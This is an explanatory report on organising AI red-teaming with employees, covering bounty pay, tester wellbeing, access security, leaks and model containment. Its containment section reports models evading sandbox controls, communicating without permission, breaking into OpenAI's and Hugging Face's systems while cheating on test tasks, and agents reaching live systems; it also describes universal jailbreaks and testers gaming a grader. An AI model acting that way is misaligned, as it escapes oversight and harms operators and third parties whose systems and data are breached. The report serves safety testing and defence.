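| Fixed paid time | Work on any target, including slow and difficult ones | Organisers can't easily tell who is making an effort |

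One reason to pay testers by the severity of their findings is that finding a leak of customer records should earn more than finding a rude joke. But testers often can't tell how severe a finding will be when they choose what to attack. They may also dispute the grade, and the people best qualified to settle the dispute are usually the busiest.

A company that rewards only the first report of a flaw avoids paying 30 people for the same discovery. But this rule also penalises careful work, because a specialist who spends two hours confirming a flaw can lose the reward to a colleague who files a rough report after 20 minutes. The organisers can still ask for later reports without paying for them, and they need these duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain.

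Team prizes suit people who can't succeed alone, such as a chemist and a skilled jailbreaker. But in a team of five that shares its prize equally, each member receives only a fifth of what their extra effort earns. Smaller teams reduce this problem.

Testers given fixed paid time earn the same for an hour on a hard problem as for an hour on an easy one. Ganguli and colleagues instead paid most of their crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and workers could finish at least two sets an hour. A smaller group received $20 an hour. Payment per set doesn't favour easy successes, but it rewards speed, which may help explain why some workers reused the same template.

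The best arrangement for employees seems to be paid hours with assigned tasks, plus modest recognition for findings that reviewers consider new or important. The organisers could also recognise well-documented attempts that fail, since these are useful evidence too.

### Anthropic's bounties

Bounties for outside testers are much better documented than rewards for employees. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test filters meant to stop its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions.

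Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Most had answered open-ended questions on an application form, and another Claude model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. This sorts applications quickly, but a high ethics score may only show that an applicant knows what to write.

About 183 people took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They based this on usage logs and a survey in which testers may have overestimated their hours.

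The company offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the tester got answered, and paid out $95,000 in all. That is about $20 per estimated hour, or $13 to $29 across the confidence interval. The lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisement for a biological red-teaming specialist works out at about $76 an hour. A bounty can be cheap for the company because it doesn't pay testers for failed attempts.

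None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers did find a weakness in the scoring. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected points, and testers earned money for an answer that scored at least half as much as a typical one from a model without safeguards. Many testers collected points for text that would have been of little use to an attacker, by asking vaguer, more innocent questions or drawing out very long answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation had been easier to attack than the safeguards.

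A company should expect the same from its own staff if it recruits people who are good at getting around rules and pays them according to a rule. A person should therefore read every finding before it earns a reward. The half-detail threshold also gave testers little reason to continue once they reached it, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

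One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let a little more text through after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. A company about to release a product would still find this report valuable, and its reward rules should cover faults outside the part that testers were meant to attack.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Its partner in both exercises was HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions over eight levels. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first participant to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with different jailbreaks.

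Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, which is $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate attacks. The private programme had found no universal jailbreak in far more time. But its questions and rules were different, so we can't credit the public contest's success to its prizes or the number of people taking part.

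For another private programme that May, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 and gave participants access to filters it had not yet released. It kept the programme invite-only so it could respond quickly to submissions. Employees also need quick feedback, because a tester who waits three weeks to learn whether a finding was valid can't use the answer to plan the next attack.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

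OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) again offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, this time with five questions. In both programmes, OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

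On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private programme. The new amount applied to GPT-5.6, and to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. Participants apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not explain the increase, which could reflect stronger safeguards, greater concern about biological misuse or a shortage of good applicants.

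A large prize can still mean low expected pay. Suppose 100 equally skilled people compete for $50,000, only the first to succeed wins it, and there is a 20% chance that anyone succeeds. Each person's expected pay is $100. If they each spend 25 hours, that is $4 an hour, or $2 under the old prize. People probably also enter such contests for the challenge, the reputation or the cause.

### What changes for salaried staff

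Employees are paid even when an attack fails, which removes one of the main reasons to offer a large prize. If a company wants a biologist to spend two days on an attack that will probably fail, it can make the work part of her job so that she doesn't have to use her own time.

Employees may also have built the safeguard they are testing. Their knowledge is useful, but a $50,000 prize would give them a reason to keep quiet about a weakness until the contest opened, or to mention it to a friend. Without a prize, they might be reluctant to expose faults in their own work. The builders could instead explain the safeguard to other testers and attack a different team's product. They should still report any weakness they know of, but not compete for prizes on their own safeguard.

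Pressure to ship is harder to offset. An outsider usually loses nothing if a serious flaw they find delays the launch by a month, but an employee may lose a bonus or annoy the colleagues she works with every day, and a $500 prize won't make up for that. The person responsible for the launch date should not decide which findings earn rewards or write the testers' performance reviews. The organisation also needs separate safeguards against retaliation and against findings being ignored.

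Outsiders also chose to apply, whereas an employee whose manager asks for help may not feel able to refuse, particularly if colleagues have already agreed. This pressure matters most when the work involves disturbing material.

### How testing can harm the testers

Red teamers read some of the same kinds of material as content moderators, who mostly review what other people post online. But red teamers also help to create that material. To find out whether a model would write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to spend an hour speaking as a white supremacist.

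In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that this kind of role-play carries its own risks. They cite interviews in which red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some thought less of themselves as they became more skilled at the work. A leaderboard could make this worse by publicly rewarding the successes that trouble a tester most.

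Testers could plausibly feel guilty about abusing a chatbot. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text. However, stress during an experiment is not evidence of lasting harm.

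Direct evidence about red teamers is scarce, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) acknowledges. For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who worked with online content or tested AI systems, more than three quarters of them full-time employees. Only nine did any red teaming. The study also included 22 interviews, seven with people who did some red teaming. Neither sample can show how common psychological harm is among red teamers. The researchers recommend support from recruitment onwards, including better tools and help with career progress.

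Ganguli and colleagues surveyed their crowdworkers, who said they enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. But those workers had received clear warnings, could choose topics they were comfortable with and could stop after any set. Someone whose full-time job is testing for child abuse or terrorism has much less control, while an employee who spends an afternoon looking for misdated emails probably faces little risk. Protection should therefore depend on the topic and the hours.

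### Protections and the evidence for them

Testers need to know what they may see before they agree to take part. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) examines how to warn crowdworkers about risky tasks, including how specific the warning is and whether workers can act on it. Task designers are under pressure to recruit enough people, which may tempt them to keep warnings vague. An employee can make a more informed decision with a warning such as "written descriptions of sexual violence, for up to 40 minutes" than with "may contain offensive content".

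Testers should be able to refuse particular topics without giving a reason. Otherwise, someone who has survived an assault might have to tell their manager about it to avoid a related task. A private form on which testers tick the topics they will accept solves this. If too few accept a topic, the organisers have to use willing specialists, outsiders or automated attacks.

Organisers should set time limits themselves, because testers may want to continue when they should stop. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, most participants wanted more than 45 minutes even though their distress rose significantly during the session. One asked to stop ten minutes early. A 45-minute limit is a cautious starting point, but the study did not compare session lengths and so did not establish that this length is safe.

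Pendse and colleagues recommend varying testers' assignments, drawing on research into burnout among social workers. Moving a tester from hate speech to graphic violence wouldn't give them much of a break, so some assignments should involve ordinary faults. Testers with rare expertise may have nobody to rotate with.

Testers who play an abuser can borrow techniques that actors use to separate themselves from a role. Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate computer profile for attacks and talking afterwards about how it felt. They took these ideas from other professions and did not test them on red teamers, but the ideas take little effort to try. Content moderators make images smaller and turn off the sound, and studies suggest that showing images in greyscale can reduce the burden without impairing moderators' judgment, but these measures have no obvious equivalent for text.

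Companies often offer counselling, but the evidence for it is mixed. Pendse and colleagues describe research on content moderators in which talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were both associated with lower distress, but using the services was not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't prove that it fails. Moderators' reasons for avoiding counselling included fear that the counsellor would tell their employer and fear of traumatising the counsellor.

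Counsellors should be independent of the company and know something about red teaming. The company should state clearly that confidentiality agreements don't stop testers from talking about how the work affects them. Paid peer supporters may help people who would rather talk to someone who has done the job. Contractors in the same exercise need access to the same support. One content moderator had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist because she lacked the necessary insurance.

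Testers also benefit from hearing what changed because of their work. Content moderators felt most motivated when they knew they had helped someone, although they seldom found out. Telling testers that their finding led to a new safeguard takes almost no effort and may raise morale more than a gift card would.

### Testing for abuse of one's own group

Testing can be harder on employees who belong to a group that the model might insult. The 20 participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* tried to get chatbots to express a strong stereotype in South Korea about graduates of universities outside Seoul. All of them had attended such universities.

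Participants' distress and negative feelings rose by what statisticians would call large amounts. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although the fall in group esteem only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. One participant said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support.

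Testers could be hurt when they got a model to insult them, because the insults were convincing. One participant whose attempts failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly drawn on his own experiences to try to get a chatbot to call him inferior, while others took comfort when the model defended them. Many were proud of their work and felt that they were protecting people like themselves, and most were willing to take part again.

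This happened despite unusually careful protections. The researchers screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and excluded seven. They warned participants about the content, promised full pay to anyone who stopped, watched for distress, and provided a meditation break and a debriefing. No participant reported sustained distress, but the researchers did no long-term follow-up. Without a comparison group, they also couldn't determine how much of the distress came from the personal topic, or which protections helped.

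An independent clinician should do any trauma screening, because few employees would want their company to hold the results. The researchers suggest teaching testers beforehand how models produce biased text, so that they are less likely to take an insult as society's view of them. They would also count safe answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed without being insulted by the model.

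In Google DeepMind's STAR study, belonging to the targeted group mattered for recognising hate speech but made no clear difference to getting a model to produce it. The employer could therefore also ask other colleagues to write many of the attacks, and volunteers from the group to review a selection of the answers. The volunteers would still see insults but wouldn't have to play the person making them.

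The burden is heavier for employees from small groups. Suppose eight of a company's 400 employees belong to a particular group and each exercise needs four of them. If they take turns, each will take part in every second exercise, while an engineer who is one of 100 sharing ten places will take part in one in ten. The company should invite everyone without singling out those eight, limit how often anyone does this work, and pay outside reviewers when too few employees volunteer.

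## Keeping unreleased models and findings secure

Everyone who joins a red-teaming exercise gets access to something that attackers, competitors or journalists might want. Most testers need access to very little of what the company has to protect.

### What an exercise exposes

| Asset | What an outsider could do with it | Does an ordinary tester need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model on other computers, without filters or monitoring | No |
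| Access to a model with few safeguards | Get detailed answers that the public version would refuse | No, only a few domain experts do |
| Design of the safeguards | Search for weak points systematically | A short description is usually enough |
| Log of working attacks | Repeat or adapt the attacks | Their own entries and some harmless examples |
| Hazardous technical answers | Use them, even after the developer has repaired the model | No, only the experts who judge them do |
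| Product plan | Tell a competitor or the press what is coming | Only the feature they are testing |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security around Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released under its third tier of protection. That tier's security rules focus on the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, because a thief who had them could run the model without Anthropic's filters and monitoring. A tester with a chat window can do much less, because they only exchange text with the company's servers and the company can cut them off at any moment.

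Weights also take a long time to copy because the files are so large and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. At the same speed, someone could copy a log of 10,000 conversations, at five kilobytes each, in 50 seconds, so the log needs other protection.

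A login to a helpful-only model would save an attacker a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the outsiders who beat all eight levels of its public jailbreaking contest each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Jailbroken answers were also less detailed, averaging 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for helpful-only answers. The real gap is probably smaller, because contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

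Knowledge of the safeguards helps attackers too. OpenAI showed outside testers of GPT-5.6 how its classifiers labelled each message and how its safety monitor reasoned. OpenAI says this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. The UK AI Security Institute, which also saw the exact wording of the policies, often developed universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks within hours. Nobody ran the same test without the extra information, so we can't tell how much time it saved. An employee playing an ordinary customer doesn't need this information, and having it would make the role less realistic.

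A log of working attacks becomes less dangerous as the developer fixes the faults. Anthropic estimates that adjusting its filters often takes one to ten days, while a new kind of defence can take weeks or months. But a hazardous technical answer stays useful to anyone who has copied it, which is one reason to keep some material from most staff. Complete secrecy, however, would prevent developers from learning from outsiders. OpenAI showed selected outsiders its unpublished scenarios for new biological threats, and what it learned helped it develop six new tasks for testing its safeguards.

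### How the risk grows with the crowd

Suppose that each tester leaks something with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* testers is then:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1%, an illustrative figure, the chance is about 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 30% for 350, roughly the size of Meta's group for Llama 2. Each extra tester adds almost as much risk as the one before, but later testers tend to find fewer new flaws.

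No public data give the value of *q* for employees, and a company's record of no leaks may be less reassuring than it seems. If 1,000 people have taken part in past exercises without a leak, *q* could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a group of 350 would have a 65% chance of at least one leak. Some past leaks may also have gone unnoticed.

The probability of a leak depends heavily on what people can reach and for how long. An engineer who keeps an access key on a laptop for months has many more chances to make a mistake than someone who tests in a supervised two-hour session. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak during a two-week exercise, the chance of a leak among 20 people is about 2%. If nobody closes their accounts for a year, it rises to about 41%, the same as for 520 people over two weeks.

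Tiers of access let a large group take part without giving everyone the most sensitive version. If all 350 people in the example can use a helpful-only model, the chance that someone leaks access to it is 30%. If only ten can use it and the other 340 test a guarded release candidate, that chance falls to 1%. The chance of a leak involving either model is still 30%, but most of those leaks would expose a product that the company is about to release anyway.

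The ten experts may be riskier than average, since their access is worth more to a thief. If *q* is 1% for each of them, the chance of a leak involving the helpful-only model is nearly 10%, so even a small group needs stricter controls. OpenAI vets and monitors outside users of its cybersecurity models more closely when they use more permissive versions. Anthropic checks outside organisations by hand before exempting them from certain filters, and pays specialist firms to watch for access keys stolen from those organisations.

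A middle tier is useful for employees who need to change the system prompt or turn off one filter to find out which layer failed. Even testers in the lowest tier can get a hazardous answer if a jailbreak succeeds. They should stop when an answer looks dangerous, flag it without copying it, and let a specialist take over. This will occasionally interrupt a tester unnecessarily, since laypeople often can't tell whether an alarming answer is accurate.

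### Controls and what they cost

To access Anthropic's model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic argues that this makes an attacker who takes over one person's account less likely to reach the weights.

Ordinary testers don't need this approval to use a chat window, but it would be sensible to require it for helpful-only access. The main drawback is delay, since a tester in Singapore who has an idea at four in the afternoon may have to wait for an approver in California to wake up. The organisers can reduce this delay by naming approvers in several time zones.

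If each tester has a named account, the company can remove one person without shutting down the exercise and can see whether someone who has left the project is still logging in. A shared password is quicker to set up for a workshop, but after a leak the company would have to lock everyone out. Named accounts can also make testers more cautious about what they type.

To control access to unreleased models, OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, limits how many requests they can make, reviews who has access and watches for unusual activity, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A limit on requests makes it harder to extract large amounts of material. It can also stop a tester from repeating an attack 50 times to measure how often it works, so organisers should be able to raise the limit for a particular test.

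Managed devices are laptops that the company configures and monitors. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on its devices, which blocks some malware but would also block a script that a tester had just written. Employees who test on their own phones might find faults that nobody sees on a company laptop. The organisers could allow personal phones for testing the guarded release candidate and require managed devices for anything more sensitive.

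Logs help investigators find out what leaked, and the triage team needs them too. But they are also a valuable target for attackers, and they may contain personal material, such as a tester's experience of discrimination, that the tester never meant a security officer to read. The company should say beforehand who can read the logs and when it will delete the entries.

Testers' access should end on a fixed date. This can be too early if a tester is still working out the cause of a fault, or if the developers want the same person to try the repaired version. Letting testers request another week with one click solves most of this problem, if someone answers the requests.

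Marking outputs can help trace a leak. For text, the interface can show the tester's account code faintly behind the conversation, so that it appears in screenshots. The code should stay out of the text that the model reads, because it might change the model's answers. A leaker can still retype the conversation without the code. Some testers will also hesitate to provoke offensive text that appears over their own code.

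Hazardous findings need separate storage. Salesforce advises letting many teams read the log, which suits ordinary faults such as the misdated cake, but not a working method of getting dangerous biological advice from the model. For these findings, the main log can hold a reference number, the severity and the part of the system at fault. The full conversation goes into a restricted store, open only to the expert who judges the answer and the people who repair the fault.

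Limiting each finding to reviewers who need to know about it can slow repairs and hide patterns. Two testers may find the same weakness through different subjects, and nobody will notice if no reviewer can read both reports. At least one person should therefore have access to all the restricted findings. AiNews, summarising a report in the Financial Times, describes strict rules at OpenAI, where only cleared staff could discuss certain projects, even in shared offices. Such a rule would make it awkward to run an exercise meant to bring departments together.

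### What the developers' insider programmes cover

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card mentions an "Insider-Risk" programme, which the company runs alongside teams for threat intelligence and for detecting and responding to attacks. The card says only that these programmes are meant to identify and block emerging threats quickly. It does not state the size of the Insider-Risk programme, how it monitors staff or how many incidents it has stopped, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

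In Anthropic's more detailed 2025 documents, the third-tier security standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Insiders count as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have access to systems that process model weights or can request it temporarily. Basic insiders have no such access, so a lawyer who tests through a chat window is presumably basic, while an engineer who can request temporary access is sophisticated.

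Before 14 May 2025, the exclusion was narrower and explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, according to Anthropic's published change history. The company activated the standard that month and said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The standard would cover most employee red teamers, but it concerns theft of weights, so it offers no assurance about someone who photographs a list of working jailbreaks.

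### How early access has leaked

In all four cases, people could use models that the developer had not released. None of the accounts reports a theft of weights.

| Case | Cause | Who was responsible | How long access lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, November 2024 | Deliberate protest | Outside testers | About three hours |
| xAI, spring 2025 | Mistake | An employee | At least 59 days |
| xAI, July 2025 | Mistake | A US government employee | At least a day |
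| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorised access through a supplier | A group that included a contractor | About two weeks or more |

A group of artists who had volunteered to test Sora, OpenAI's then unreleased video generator, let anyone use it through a public page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the group accused the company of using them for publicity and complained that hundreds of artists had done unpaid testing. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and confirmed that it had paused access.

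The artists had agreed not to share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). People who felt badly treated leaked access anyway, so fair pay and a way to complain are also security measures. TechCrunch noted that most of the leaked clips carried OpenAI's visible watermark, which would not by itself show which tester had leaked the access.

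xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more ordinary problem. One of its technical staff accidentally published an access key in a public code repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key opened at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them unreleased. Several had names that referred to SpaceX or to unannounced versions of Grok, so even the list of models revealed part of the company's plans.

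GitGuardian, a firm that searches public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when the firm contacted xAI's security team directly. Someone removed the repository a few hours later. Such alerts should go to a team that can cancel the key at once, since an employee may miss the email or be too embarrassed to report it.

In July, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally published another xAI key, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The key gave access to at least 52 models. CPO Magazine reported that the key disappeared from the public page soon after a warning but still worked the next day. Deleting a published key does not help if someone has already copied it, so the company has to cancel it first.

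Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a small online group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release and had used it regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information from an earlier leak at another supplier.

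Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but this did not confirm every detail of the report. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group said to have gained access reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that partners who host its models must match its security controls, including protection against insiders. Those rules were meant to protect the model's weights, but people can misuse access to a model without reaching the weights.

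Only the first xAI leak involved the developer's own employee, and nothing in the report suggests that this person was red teaming. Four cases that became public are not enough to tell whether employees leak more or less often than outsiders. Leaks are also not always independent of each other. The Sora testers shared a grievance, and a weakness at a supplier can expose a model no matter how few people are testing it.

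The formula can include a shared weakness of this kind. If it causes a leak with probability *s*, the total chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *s* at 3% and *q* at 0.1%, cutting the group from 100 people to 20 reduces the chance from about 12% to 5%. Removing the remaining 20 would still leave a 3% chance. Once the group is down to 20, checking the supplier would reduce the risk more than excluding another employee.

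### Anonymous testers and traceable leaks

Investigators want to know who typed each message, but an organisation that records testers' names with their offensive messages may lose the kind of unconventional attacks that Salesforce got from its anonymous testers.

Code numbers let reviewers question testers without knowing their names, and can also make a leak traceable. Reviewers and managers see only the code, and someone outside the testers' chain of command keeps the list that links codes to names. Opening that list should require approval from two people, much like Anthropic's rule for model weights, and evidence of a leak or a serious threat. A tester's bad joke or disappointing number of findings would not justify opening it.

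This does not make anyone completely anonymous. If the invented company has only one employment lawyer, everyone will know who wrote the questions about unfair dismissal. Testers also have to trust whoever keeps the list, so an outside firm may be a better choice than the security department. The company should explain these limits before people choose what to test. It should also say whom they may talk to about safety concerns, including any outside evaluators, so that they don't have to guess whether speaking up counts as a leak.

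The case for real names is stronger for the helpful-only tier because it has few testers, the possible harm is greater and the company has to know who the testers are to approve their access. Reviewers can still receive the conversations without names.

### Containing the model

A model that can use tools may also do damage that no tester intended. Before giving staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour internally for 24 hours to gain assurance that it would not damage the company's internal systems. This was Anthropic's first review of this kind. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

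A one-day review can catch frequent faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a model does something destructive in one task out of 10,000, a review of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Anthropic found problems in its safety processes after it began using the model internally, and the card describes a few troubling actions by early versions. A one-day review makes sense as a first check, but the company still has to monitor the model once employees start using it.

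OpenAI had a much more serious failure that July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated with each other without permission and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

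The models were largely trying to cheat on their test tasks. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other during the incident. Organisers of such tests should therefore give a model a way to stop when it can't solve a task, and people should end attempts that go on too long.

The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a later test, the company found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. Organisers who remove safeguards to learn what a model can do therefore need to contain it more securely.

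People also missed warnings. One internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant that activity was. Staff repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. The wider activity was discovered only after a security alert on 19 July.

OpenAI does not attribute the delay to secrecy, but strict need-to-know rules could easily cause a similar one. A company can restrict access to the details of an attack and still tell everyone who can stop a test that a model has left its test environment.

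OpenAI has since added stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests with tools. For models like GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers every use with tools, which would presumably include an employee red-teaming exercise. If the monitoring produces one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

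OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. However, the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks while engineers strengthened the systems. One large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also built a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A simulation based on a past incident is a useful regression test, but it can't rule out a different kind of escape.

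Other developers have had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models reached live systems from a misconfigured third-party test environment, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The company blamed its operational security as well as the models' behaviour. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and removed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model then took unauthorised actions online, though the institute found no resulting harm.

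Containment can interfere with red teaming. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may slow or stop legitimate work, and a tester trying to provoke misuse will probably trigger it often. The organisers should still leave it on, because the model is most likely to misbehave during the exercise. They should also have someone on call who knows the planned attacks, can tell them from a real escape and can quickly restart a harmless test.

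The invented company's email assistant needs simpler precautions. Testers should use made-up mailboxes on a system that can't send email outside, and an engineer should confirm that outgoing email is blocked before testing starts. If the assistant follows a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the message stays in a test outbox. Employees who only exchange text with a model that has no tools don't need this containment.

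## What outsiders and machines find that employees miss

Even in a large red-teaming exercise, employees will probably resemble each other more than they resemble the company's customers. Many have similar degrees and use AI every day, so adding more of them may not reveal the flaws that the first few missed.

### What employees have trouble seeing

Employees can miss failures because they know how the product is meant to work. Suppose a company's email assistant can't see users' calendars. The staff know this, so they don't ask it about appointments. On the first day after release, a customer asks the assistant whether she is free on Thursday, and it makes up an answer.

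Loyalty can have a similar effect, even without pressure from a manager. Someone who wants the product to succeed may judge an ambiguous answer leniently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "blind spots" and "self-confirmation" among the problems that outside assessors guard against, but it explains company policy and doesn't measure either problem. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which employees and outsiders attacked the same model for the same number of hours, so we don't know how large the blind spots are.

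Employees are also poor substitutes for some users. A 12-year-old may never mention her age and may believe whatever the chatbot tells her. Someone in crisis may talk about work for an hour before hinting at suicide, while an employee who has read the self-harm policy will probably hint too clearly. A company can't responsibly recruit suicidal people as testers, but it can ask clinicians who have treated suicidal patients to play these users or write the test conversations.

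Replaying real conversations is another way to include such users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three related models, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and had the new model rewrite the last answer. An automated system then labelled the results. This method predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. If staff collected 10,000 answers from each model, they would expect five cases of disallowed sexual content from the old model and seven from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

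OpenAI used a lenient statistical test, so even these changes are uncertain. The method also can't show where a whole conversation with the new model would have led, because the older model wrote the earlier answers. A company launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to replay.

### What employees can do that outsiders can't

In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues gave OpenAI's four reasons for using outside red teamers: to discover new risks, stress-test mitigations, add expertise and get an independent assessment. Red teamers discovered, for example, that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's own voice. In principle, a large and varied staff could do the first three, but employees can't provide an independent assessment, however skilled or honest they are.

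Employees know which parts of the system the engineers worry about, and they can test those parts months before an outsider has signed a contract. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal teams where legal or intellectual-property concerns make outside testing impractical. They also note that outsiders with early access may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. Their comments over several weeks led OpenAI to change the final procedure.

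The case for testing early became much stronger after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer the kind of early testing it recommends. But a test of release candidates would indeed have missed the research model behind most of the activity.

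Employees can also return week after week and learn from earlier attempts, though outsiders can do this too if the company keeps hiring them. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on many launches, so they didn't have to start from scratch. However, a firm in a long relationship may become less independent because it hopes for the next contract. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results, but this doesn't guarantee that it will hire a critical firm again.

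### The GPT-5.6 comparison

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 allows a rough comparison of different testers on one release.

| Tester | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | More than 700,000 GPU hours | The best attack fell from 10% success to 0% after repairs |
| Four private organisations | More than a month, starting on 3 June 2026 | An unstated number of findings, all mitigated before launch |
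| UK AI Security Institute | Several rounds, total hours not given | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours |
| OpenAI's employees | Not given | Not reported separately |

The automated search used as much computing as 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips could do in 29 days. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from the search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many the model completed despite its safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after further repairs.

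That 0% applies to a single attack. After each round of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported, and the institute then found others. Some kept working throughout long agentic tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. At launch, the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A developer that has defeated its own best attack therefore still knows little about what a different attacker will try.

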